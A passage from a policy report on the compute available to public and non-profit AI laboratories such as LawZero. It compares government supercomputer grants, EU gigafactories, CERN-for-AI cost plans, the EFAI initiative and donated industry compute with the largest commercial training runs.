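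Companies may also adopt only the part of the method that suits them. A developer could buy a guardrail trained by fine-tuning, which is cheap and makes its agents easier to sell, without funding the general predictor trained from scratch. Donors and governments would then still have to pay for that predictor, which is the version the safety theorem covers.

LawZero can now easily afford to compare Scientist AI with ordinary models at up to 10 billion parameters. The largest pair of runs would take about 7% of the compute budget if LawZero spends 80% of its grant on compute. Donations could also have covered that, but with little left for anything else. Governments would have good reason to ask for the results before paying for a larger cluster.

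## What have governments built with public supercomputers?

Governments can support large AI models by giving developers time on supercomputers they already own instead of cash. France did this for BLOOM in 2022, and Switzerland did it for Apertus in 2025. In June 2026, the EU promised the EUROPA consortium up to 2.5% of its supercomputer network for a year. These grants are very large by academic standards, but the gap in computing power between them and the biggest commercial training runs has grown from a factor of about 6.5 for BLOOM to perhaps 400 for EUROPA.

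### How governments hand out processor time

Public supercomputers serve hundreds of research groups at once. Each group applies with a description of its project and the processor time it needs. Engineers check that its software runs well on the machine, other scientists judge the research, and a committee divides the hours among the best proposals. Unused hours usually expire within a year. Groups submit their programs to a queue, and many centres stop any job after a day or two, so longer jobs have to be saved partway and resubmitted.

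The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking runs several calls of this kind for the EU's network. One is for scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects, though high demand may have limited the availability of some machines. According to Granted AI, small companies can get a first trial within two working days and can apply for "Fast Lane" access at any time. Fast Lane grants go up to 50,000 GPU-hours. At the H100 rate used earlier, that is 7 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model on almost four trillion tokens.

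A university group can do a lot with 50,000 GPU-hours, but they would last only about 12 hours on the 4,096 processors Apertus used at its peak. The 8.8 million GPU-hours needed to train such a model could instead support about 175 Fast Lane projects. Reviewers would have to believe that one model is worth more than all of those projects, and the whole allocation is lost if the run fails. The centre also has to leave some processors idle while it waits for other jobs to finish, so that all 4,096 are free at the same time.

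Officials have often split up even the resources meant for large models. In 2024, four start-ups shared the prize in a European Commission contest for large-scale AI, which was €1 million and 8 million hours on two supercomputers, according to LUMI, one of the two machines, based in Finland. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open multilingual models, received over 10 million GPU-hours, but they were spread across four machines.

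### BLOOM and Apertus

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face. France's research agencies gave the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. The supercomputing centre reserved a new block of 416 A100 processors for BLOOM, so the project did not have to compete for time in the ordinary queue. Training used 384 of the processors for about three and a half months, and the rest were spares.

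BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and took roughly 20% more compute to train. It did worse than GPT-3 in English. In a comparison Stanford researchers published in late 2022, BLOOM answered 30% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects on which random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3 scored 42%, and the best OpenAI model in the comparison scored 57%.

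Only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was in English, because BigScience wanted to cover 46 languages. That probably explains part of the difference. But Meta's OPT, another model of this size, scored only 32% after training mostly on English, so inexperience or weaker data may have mattered as much.

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each containing a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers estimated that a run like this takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $18 million.

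Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is an unusually good comparison for Switzerland's Apertus because it has the same number of parameters and trained on about the same amount of text. Before post-training, both models averaged about 67% on a set of general language tests, but Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming. Llama 3.1 70B came out 14 months before Apertus and was not Meta's best model even then. DeepSeek's V3 came out nine months before Apertus, used about half as much compute, and was considerably better at mathematics and programming.

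About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English. The developers removed material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including text collected before the owners objected, and changed the training objective so that the model would memorise less. They also published the parameters, data recipe and code. Accepting these limits was a large part of the project's purpose, though a commercial laboratory would have had little reason to do so. The Swiss team says later versions may specialise in fields such as law, climate and health.

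### EUROPA's prize in FLOP

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge gave its prize to a single winner. A private company had to lead each consortium, and applicants needed both a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all official EU languages, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. LawZero could not have led a bid, because it is a non-profit and has trained no such model.

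The winner was a consortium led by Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks and other regulated businesses. The consortium's partners include Fraunhofer, the German network of applied research institutes. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) states the aim as a model that would outperform the state of the art on a range of relevant tasks.

The Commission gave the prize as a percentage, so converting it into FLOP takes an estimate of the whole network. JUPITER, in Germany, is the largest EuroHPC machine and has the capacity of about 24,000 H100s, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Adding LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and the smaller systems, weighted by the speed of their chips, brings the total to roughly 40,000. Then:

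2.5% × 40,000 H100s × 8,760 hours = 8.8 million GPU-hours

8.8 million GPU-hours × 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 60% of the compute estimated for GPT-4, 2.5% of the estimate for Grok 4, and 0.25% of what the largest training runs may use at the end of 2026. Renting the same computing time would cost about $18 million. The prize could grow if it includes part of Alice Recoque, a French machine that EuroHPC JU expects in 2027 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

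Training a conventional 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take three times the compute the prize provides. EUROPA's target is feasible because its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. If it uses 20–40 billion, training on the same text would take 1.8–3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving most of the allocation for experiments. The final run would then use about as much compute as DeepSeek V3's from December 2024.

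AI Central's claim that 2.5% of EuroHPC is more compute than any European private company has built looks wrong. The same article mentions a Mistral data centre near Paris with 13,800 NVIDIA processors, and Domyn has a cluster of 5,760 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. At about 2.3 times the H100's speed, Domyn's chips could supply 13 times as much compute in a year as the public prize. Domyn has other customers, so EUROPA may get only part of that compute, but the result will depend at least as much on how much of the cluster Domyn sets aside as on the public prize.

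The table compares each of the three projects with the largest run of the same date that has a public estimate. For EUROPA, it uses the projection for the end of 2026 instead.

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Released July 2022 | Released September 2025 | Selected June 2026 |
| Machine | Jean Zay | Alps | Several EuroHPC machines |
| GPU-hours | 1.1 million (A100) | 8.8 million (GH200) | 8.8 million (H100 equivalents) |
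| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion | Over 400 billion |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | n/a |
| FLOP | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Up to 1.2 × 10^25, including experiments |
| Value of the compute | €3 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Largest run | 2.5 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^27 (projected) |
| Gap | 6.5-fold | 80-fold | 400-fold |

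Public allocations grew about 30-fold in the four years between BLOOM and EUROPA, while the largest runs grew about 2,000-fold if the projection is right.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's next machines would be several times larger. It wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", four medium-sized and three large. Companies would build and run them, and public bodies would buy some of the processor time for about five years.

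| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in phase 1 (H100 equivalents) | At least 25,000 | At least 40,000 |
| Processors in phase 2 | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. The EU hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, because phase 2 depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed on. The EU also caps its share at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If national governments contributed the same amount, public buyers would cover about a third of the equipment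 cost and none of the cost of the buildings.

Researchers, public bodies and companies could use the sites. Users from outside the EU would have to pass a security check, and a public body overseeing each site would have to approve access for foreign users who raise security concerns. LawZero's Berlin office might make an application simpler.

A large site in its first phase could in principle train a model with a quarter of Grok 4's compute, since running 40,000 H100s for 90 days gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But public users would control much less compute. They would spend €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. Of that, 60% is for the services that researchers use to build and train models, and the rest is for ready-made AI services aimed mainly at public administrations and small companies. At about €1.75 per H100-hour, the training share would buy 27 million hours a year, or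 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, for all the site's public users combined. Managed services usually cost more than bare processors, though the EU is asking for volume discounts.

The contract terms also don't guarantee the most important requirement for a large training run, an undivided block of processors. Operators must offer one for exceptionally heavy jobs, but only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". A commercial customer with a firm booking could therefore delay a public project that needs 20,000 chips at once.

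The timetable has slipped several times. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025, and at one point officials expected to choose the winners by the end of that year. The call opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the large sites later got until 30 December, but the Commission still planned to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la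 UE*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, hoped that projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Operators then have up to 18 months to open, so the first sites might not open until spring 2029. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year until the end of 2028, they would use about a thousand times the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of the 90-day run above. That growth may well slow, and operators can install more processors than the minimum, but the largest runs would probably still be far beyond what these sites could do.

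Three participants in the process described growing scepticism among potential bidders about the business case, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relayed another outlet's report. Industry experts told that outlet that their main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent processors to train their own models, followed by uncertainty about how much public money will arrive. The lack of demand could help a publicly funded laboratory, because an operator with idle processors should be willing to offer a good price and a long reservation to a customer that can pay to train a large model.

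### Britain and Canada

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips and cost about £225 million. British researchers and small companies can use the resource for free. The entry-level route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, which fits the usual pattern of many small grants. Running all of Isambard-AI for a year would supply about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the compute used to train Grok 4. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which implies roughly 100,000 chips of the same speed, about the minimum for one large gigafactory.

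Canada announced a C$2 billion programme for sovereign compute in 2024. It set aside up to C$700 million for private data centres, including the money for Cohere, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for processor time. The subsidy for smaller companies covers up to two-thirds of the bill for computing in Canada and half for computing abroad. Academics mostly compete once a year for time on the existing national machines, which have hundreds of top AI processors each, compared with thousands in Isambard-AI.

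LawZero's planned cluster might have around 3,500 H100 equivalents if it gets most of the government grant. The cluster would be smaller than Isambard-AI, but LawZero would not have to share it or reapply every year. It could supply about 31 million GPU-hours a year, 3.5 times EUROPA's prize, which would make it more useful for a single large project than a small share of a larger machine.

### Too little money, or too many users?

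EUROPA's prize provides about 1/400 of the compute projected for the largest training runs at the end of 2026. If all of EuroHPC spent a year on a single run, it would supply about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of Grok 4's run and a tenth of the 2026 projection. On paper, then, the 400-fold gap consists of a factor of 10 from lack of money and a factor of 40 from dividing EuroHPC's capacity.

That exaggerates the importance of the division. The machines are in different countries and use chips from different makers, so they could not easily train one model together, and no government would shut out every climate scientist and physicist for a year. Giving one project a third of JUPITER for a year would be bold but imaginable. The project would receive about 10^26 FLOP, which is eight times EUROPA's prize but still only a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest runs. Closing the rest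 of the gap would require more spending.

Covering many languages takes much less compute. If the 40% of Apertus's text in other languages did nothing for its English scores, a developer interested only in English could have saved 40% of the compute, a factor of 1.7. For BLOOM, whose text was 30% English, the factor is 3.3. Both are upper limits, because models transfer some knowledge between languages. Covering all 24 official EU languages may reduce EUROPA's effective compute by a similar amount, but a factor of two or three is small compared with 400. DeepSeek V3 outperformed Apertus with half the compute, which suggests that experience and better data help at least as much as dropping the extra languages would.

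A non-agentic laboratory would not need to support 24 languages unless its funders insisted, but Scientist AI may need more compute than an ordinary model, with a middle guess of twice as much and a top estimate of about six times. Public supercomputers would suit the laboratory better in its early years than later. The proposed comparison at 10 billion parameters needs about 850,000 GPU-hours for the ordinary model and 5 million for a Scientist AI version at the top of that range. A single grant the size of EUROPA's would cover both.

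## Would a CERN for AI be large enough?

Governments could put the compute they now split among hundreds of projects into one joint laboratory. Supporters call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The most detailed plan would cost €31.5 billion over three years. If European governments had ordered the chips when the plan came out in 2024, the planned laboratory could have done training runs within a factor of two of the largest in 2026. The laboratory that seven governments launched in December 2026 has about a thirtieth of the plan's yearly budget.

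### How CERN works

In 1953, twelve European states signed the treaty that founded CERN. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its national income, so Germany now pays about a fifth, but every member has one vote on the governing council. The treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results public. CERN's staff mainly build and run the accelerators, which are all at one site, while thousands of visiting university scientists carry out most of the experiments.

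The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in December 1949. The treaty establishing CERN took effect almost five years later, and the laboratory's first accelerator started in 1957. In November 1959, ten years after the proposal, its second machine, the Proton Synchrotron, became the most powerful accelerator in the world, though an American one overtook it within a year. The Large Hadron Collider took 24 years, from a first workshop in 1984 to the first beam in 2008.

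Accelerators improved slowly enough for CERN's approach to work. For several decades, the highest energy physicists could reach grew roughly tenfold every seven years, or about 27-fold in ten years. If the largest AI training run grew fivefold a year, it would grow almost ten-million-fold in the same time. That growth surely can't last a decade, but a public AI laboratory would still have to move much faster than CERN did.

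CERN also had help from its main competitor. In 1952 its designers visited Brookhaven National Laboratory, where physicists had just found a way to focus a beam with much smaller magnets. The Americans shared the idea freely, and the Europeans replaced their safe design with one that nobody had built, which more than doubled their target energy. Particle physics had almost no commercial value, so governments lost little by agreeing to publish everything. The leading AI companies are unlikely to share their methods as freely.

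### Four plans with the same name

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". They have quite different purposes.

Some projects likened to CERN are shared facilities. *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, compares the EU's planned gigafactories with CERN's accelerator, which brings together scientists from all over the world. The European Commission (2025) called the public-private partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI". But the gigafactories are more like cloud providers, because companies will run them at several sites and sell the processor time. The EU also has RAISE, a "virtual institute" that gives scientists data, computing power and expertise for using AI. Its budget is €107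 million, according to Digital Watch's *EU invests €107 million in RAISE for AI in science*, which would rent about 60 million GPU-hours on H100s if RAISE spent it on nothing else. LawZero could run experiments at a shared facility, but nobody there would have the job of building a non-agentic model.

Other proposals are for a laboratory that employs its own researchers and trains its own frontier models. Estimates for such a laboratory range from €25 billion to €110 billion.

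A safety research centre would instead test other developers' models or look for safer ways to build them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has spoken of a "CERN for AGI" that would coordinate international safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. In 2023 Bengio argued for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, partly because a single laboratory could fail or come under one government's control. A safety research centre could do much of its work on open-weight models at modest cost, but building a non-agentic guardrail as capable as the best agents would take a frontier laboratory's budget.

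The most ambitious idea is to merge the existing laboratories. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian project, so that developers could take time over safety instead of racing each other. This is the only version that would start at the frontier, because the companies would bring their models, staff and data centres. But they would have to give up their independence just as their businesses have begun to earn a lot of money.

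### The €31.5 billion plan, line by line

The most detailed plan for a frontier laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues proposed buying 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 "superchips", each containing two Blackwell AI processors. They thought this would make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026. The chips would sit on one to five campuses linked by fast connections, and most researchers would work together in one separate hub.

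Juijn and colleagues published the assumptions behind each cost, so anyone can check them. The largest discrepancy is in the cost of electricity. They assume computing equipment that needs 470 megawatts and runs at 80% of capacity, with another quarter added for cooling and other losses, at €0.07 per kilowatt-hour. There are 26,280 hours in three years, so:

470,000 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 26,280 hours × €0.07 = €0.86 billion

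The chart shows €1.5 billion, which would be right at a price of about €0.12. The network figure, by contrast, is too low. Connections within each rack add 28% to the price of the chips and connections between racks add 15%, which gives €5.6 billion, but the chart shows €5 billion. The two errors almost cancel, so the total is still €31.5 billion.

The power requirement of 470 megawatts looks too low, however. It allows 2.35 kilowatts for each of the 200,000 superchips, but NVIDIA's standard rack, which holds 36 of them, draws about 120 kilowatts, or 3.3 kilowatts per superchip. At that rate, the site would need about 667 megawatts, which raises the cost of both buildings and electricity.

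The last column of the table estimates what the same amount of computing would cost in late 2026. No public price list for that date covers a purchase this large, so the estimate applies the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar to the chips and the network for two years. It keeps the higher power requirement.

| Item | Assumptions | CFG's figure | Recalculated | At 667 MW | At late-2026 chip prices |
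|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | €13 billion | €13.0 billion | €13.0 billion | €5.9 billion |
| Network | 43% of the chip price | €5 billion | €5.6 billion | €5.6 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per MW | €6.5 billion | €6.6 billion | €9.3 billion | €9.3 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kWh | €1.5 billion | €0.9 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
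| Staff | 3,000 at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Other operations | Fixed sum | €1 billion | €1.0 billion | €1.0 billion | €1.0 billion |
| Total | Three years | €31.5 billion | €31.5 billion | €34.7 billion | €24.4 billion |

The same computing would therefore cost between €24 billion and €35 billion today, depending on whether strong demand has kept chip prices up. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, 667 megawatts would cost $29 billion, or about €26 billion at $1.15 to the euro. The corrected plan spends a similar amount, €28 billion, on chips, network and buildings, so its prices seem realistic.

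The schedule is less realistic. The electricity bill covers three full years, but a site this large takes about two years to build, so the machines would run for only one of the three years. Governments would have to find more money to keep using them.

### What the money would buy

A superchip contains two Blackwell processors, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 200,000 superchips equal about 920,000 H100s. Training one model on all of them for 90 days would take 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest training runs may use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026. Juijn and colleagues set a good target for 2026, if the five campuses could train one model together. If the campuses worked separately, the largest possible run would be 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about the size of Grok 4's training run and a ninth of the 2026 projection.

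Nobody ordered the chips for the proposed CERN for AI. If governments approved the plan now and opened the site at the end of 2028, they would face much larger competitors but could buy better hardware with the same money.

| Case | Largest run in 90 days, FLOP | Largest run elsewhere, FLOP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on time for the end of 2026 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.8-fold |
| Same chips, open at the end of 2028 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 45-fold |
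| Same money, spent at late-2028 chip prices | 1.4 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 9-fold |
| Same money, if the largest runs only double each year | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 1.4-fold |

On current trends, €31.5 billion would just about pay for a laboratory with compute within a factor of ten of the frontier on opening day. Closing the gap would take about €170 billion for chips and networks alone. A year after opening, the gap would be 45-fold unless governments had bought more machines. If a non-agentic model needs twice the compute of an ordinary one, all these gaps double.

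Whether a CERN for AI would be large enough depends more on how fast the leading companies' largest training runs grow than on any item in its budget. If those companies run short of money or electricity and their largest training runs only double each year, the same laboratory would nearly match them. But governments have to commit the money before they know how fast the runs will grow.

Juijn and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because Europe could rent out the machines if the research failed. Their argument holds for the buildings and grid connections, but the chips would lose value quickly, and the weak demand that worries potential gigafactory operators could leave many of the chips idle.

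### A laboratory that doesn't copy the leaders

CFG wants Europe to fund several neglected approaches to trustworthy AI instead of repeating what American companies do, because, according to Juijn and colleagues, those companies have more experience, years of secret improvements to their methods and better infrastructure. They suggest three to ten research programmes, since any one could easily fail. Their examples include interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and a British programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, which Bengio had joined as scientific director. They wrote before LawZero existed, but Scientist AI would fit their list well.

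Several programmes would have to share the compute, though. The full cluster could supply about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. If three programmes shared it equally, and one used a quarter of its share for the final training run of a non-agentic model, that run would use 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost twice as much as Grok 4's. With ten programmes, it would use 2.9 × 10^26, a little over half as much as Grok 4's. If a non-agentic model needs twice the compute to be as capable as an agentic one, which is the middle guess, even the larger run would only match Grok 4 with 2025 methods. That is far more than LawZero can afford, but still short of the frontier. Instead of dividing the compute equally, the laboratory's leaders could start with small experiments and then give most of the machines to whichever method worked best.

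CFG followed this with a blueprint for the institution, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a mix of in-house teams and outside projects, with programme directors largely free to choose what to fund. This copies ARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the early internet. Member states would keep final control, and two boards of independent experts would check whether the work served the institution's mission and whether its models were ready for use. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join from the start.

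They prefer to set the laboratory up as a Joint Undertaking, the kind of EU body that runs EuroHPC. The EU can create one by regulation, without a new treaty that every national parliament has to ratify, which would save years compared with CERN. But the laboratory would then depend for much of its income on the EU's long-term budget, which governments renegotiate every seven years, whereas CERN's members pay under a treaty with no end date.

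In their blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues answer the objection that Europe is too far behind by pointing to DeepSeek, which did well with relatively few resources. They credit newer methods, especially reinforcement learning after the first phase of training. DeepSeek's example is encouraging for a European laboratory in general but much less so for one building Scientist AI, because Bengio's design rules out reinforcement learning aimed at outcomes in the world.

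### The European Future AI Initiative

France, Germany and the European Commission began planning a joint laboratory in November 2025 under a slightly different name, the European Frontier AI Initiative. They wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world, according to CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*. Bertuzzi (2026), citing an internal document, reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that by January it had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March. It launched more than eight months late.

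Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), apparently the same project, at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment for "sovereign" AI research.

EFAI will consist of a consortium of states and a non-profit company owned by the consortium. The consortium will hold the computing time, and the company will run the laboratory, hire researchers and divide the compute between projects. An advisory committee will help choose the director, the first research topics and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a German specialist in how machines can learn about cause and effect, who has written on the subject with Bengio. EFAI plans to start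 work in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce more contributors then, according to Libnanews.

That is fast compared with CERN, but a year and a half will have passed since the first announcement. At the usual rate, the largest training runs grow 11-fold in that time.

The founders put EFAI's initial resources at more than €1 billion, which leaves little more than €200 million beyond the €800 million from its private partners. At $2 an hour, the governments' 100 million GPU-hours a year would be worth about €870 million over five years, so the total can't include all of them at that price. Each country still has to settle exactly what it will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. If the governments provide all the hours, EFAI will have about €330 million a year in money, compute and engineering help, compared with an average of €10.5 billion a year in CFG's plan.

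If run on H100s, EFAI's processor-hours for a year would provide 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about an eightieth of what CFG's cluster could supply. If EFAI used a quarter of those hours on one final run, it could train a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice GPT-4's compute. The largest runs at the end of 2026 may use 140 times as much. Even EFAI's run would need about 11,400 processors working together for 90 days, and the founders have not named the sites that will provide them.

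The governments are discussing processor hours, not a fixed number of operations, so EFAI would get more than twice as much computing if they provided Blackwell processors. An agreement that specified the type of chip, or raised the number of hours each year, would provide more computing than expected from the headline figure.

Descriptions of EFAI's purpose vary. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* describes a partnership to encourage a new generation of start-ups. Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, said that the next breakthroughs in AI should happen in Europe as well as be used there, according to Super Express' *Polska rusza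 do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium*.

The planned research covers models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools that speed up science. Nothing published commits EFAI to non-agentic AI. When the project had its earlier name, its priorities included agentic AI and reinforcement learning, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

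Some of the work could still be useful to Bengio. A model that predicts how a scene will change after a push is non-agentic if it only makes predictions, and it resembles the "world model" in his 2025 design. A robotics company could use the same model to plan a robot's movements. EFAI's director will choose the first programmes, so a non-agentic project could apply for a share of the compute. A tenth of it, 10 million hours a year, would be enough for the proposed comparison between Scientist AI and ordinary models at 10 billion parameters, even by the highest estimate.

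Governments also still divide their money among projects. Germany supports EFAI, has promised up to €100 million to LawZero, and launched a separate €125 million programme in May to create new European AI laboratories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). Funding several small projects makes sense while nobody knows which method will work, but it becomes a problem once one method needs a large training run.

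### Is the idea a distraction?

Some campaigners for international AI rules oppose a CERN for AI even though they share Bengio's worries. They think safety depends mainly on political will and enforcement, and that catastrophic risks may be only a few years away. They think governments would probably build another laboratory trying to catch up, which would stay two or three generations behind and give the leaders no reason to be more careful. They would support a merger of the leading laboratories combined with a pause in development, but consider it unrealistic. They want governments to agree first on binding "red lines", things that no AI developer may do, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

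The estimated lag is about right for EFAI. At fivefold growth a year, a 140-fold gap in compute takes a little over three years to close, and a generation of models now lasts roughly a year. The estimate is too high for CFG's plan, which could start with a ninefold gap, or about 16 months, if governments bought the newest chips. But no government has offered anything close to €31.5 billion.

CFG's best reply is that a laboratory with a different method doesn't have to overtake the companies. If Scientist AI proved more honest than an ordinary model of the same size, companies could copy the method and train the large version themselves. A modest laboratory would then be worth funding, but only if companies chose to adopt a method that might make their agents less profitable, or if a law required them to.

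The two sides also disagree about whether a public laboratory would speed up the race. CFG argues that a non-profit would be free from the commercial and geopolitical pressure to release models quickly. But it also urges Europe to act at once, because costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and entry may soon be too expensive for latecomers. According to HotNews.ro, President Macron said at the Paris summit that Europeans could win the race with the United States and China, and wanted to. A laboratory launched to win that race may find it hard to tell its funders that it has chosen not to build agents.

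Campaigners for red lines point out that international agreements often start with a general commitment and add detailed rules later. Countries protected the ozone layer this way, agreeing on a framework in 1985 and on binding limits in 1987. Nuclear weapons are a poorer example because the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty could rely on an inspectorate that already had staff and experience. A public AI laboratory could train future inspectors in a similar way, although an institute that only tests models could do so for much less money.

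In principle, governments could fund research and negotiate rules at the same time. EFAI's €330 million a year comes from computing and industrial budgets, not from money set aside for diplomacy. Ministers' attention is harder to divide than money, and campaigners have some reason to fear that a government that can point to a new laboratory will feel less pressure to regulate.

Some rules would depend on the laboratory more than others. Governments could ban a dangerous kind of system without owning a large model. If they instead required every powerful agent to run behind an independent guardrail, somebody would have to build a guardrail that could evaluate the newest agents. EFAI's compute would not be enough for that, and CFG's cluster might be enough only for a year or so after it opened.

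## What does it mean to depend on compute donated by industry?

The European Future AI Initiative expects most of its first €1 billion to come from companies, partly as processor time and engineers' help. NVIDIA has donated compute to LawZero, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and a programme that connects American researchers with computers. Such gifts can arrive faster than public money. But the donor's valuation may be too high, and the donor often decides when the gift ends and what comes with it.

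### How much is a gift worth?

A company can give a laboratory chips, cloud credits, a fixed number of processor hours, a discount on reserved machines, or help from its engineers. Hours on a named chip are the easiest to value. The cloud company Voltage Park promised the American programme one million H100 GPU-hours, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). At $2 an hour, these are worth $2 million. They equal nearly three-quarters of the hours Ai2 used to train its largest OLMo 3 model.

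Credits are harder to value because the laboratory has to spend them at the donor's prices. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud in *Broadening AI innovation* (2024). For larger jobs, it offered A100s, the generation before the H100. Azure's list price for a machine with eight A100s and fast networking was then about $27 an hour, or $3.40 per processor. Specialist cloud companies rented A100s for around $1.30, though usually with slower links between machines.

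| What $20 million in credits amounts to | |
|---|---|
| A100-hours at Azure's list price | 5.9 million |
| Cost of those hours at a specialist cloud | $7.6 million |
| Cost of the same number of operations on H100s at $2 an hour | $3.7 million |

This example assumes that researchers spend all the credits on A100s at list price. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, and Microsoft may have offered researchers one too. The last row still matters most to a laboratory that wants to train a model, because it shows what the gift saves.

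NVIDIA promised the programme $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX platform, according to FedScoop. FedTech (2024) described the first offering as effectively 1,000 node-months. At eight GPUs per node, that is 5.8 million GPU-hours. If those hours account for the full $24 million, NVIDIA valued them at about $4.10 each, roughly twice the market price of an hour on an H100.

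Buying machines was cheaper than using DGX Cloud. The San Diego Supercomputer Center received $5.3 million from the NSF for 136 H100s, storage and two years of operating support, according to Bruch (2024). If they ran constantly, the chips would supply 2.4 million GPU-hours over those two years, at $2.20 each, and the centre would still own them afterwards. DGX Cloud also includes software and expert help, which account for part of the difference, but a laboratory that doesn't need the help can't exchange it for more hours. Discounts also need to be compared with prices elsewhere, since half off a price of $4.10 saves nothing for a laboratory that can rent from another provider at $2.

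Donated compute can cost the donor much less than its market price. A cloud company that donates time on idle machines pays for little more than electricity. NVIDIA keeps roughly 70–75% of its revenue as gross profit, so chips that it sells for $10 million cost it about $3 million to make. During a shortage, though, the donor loses a full-price sale for every chip it gives away, so donating is most expensive when the laboratory would find the gift hardest to replace.

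### The US National AI Research Resource

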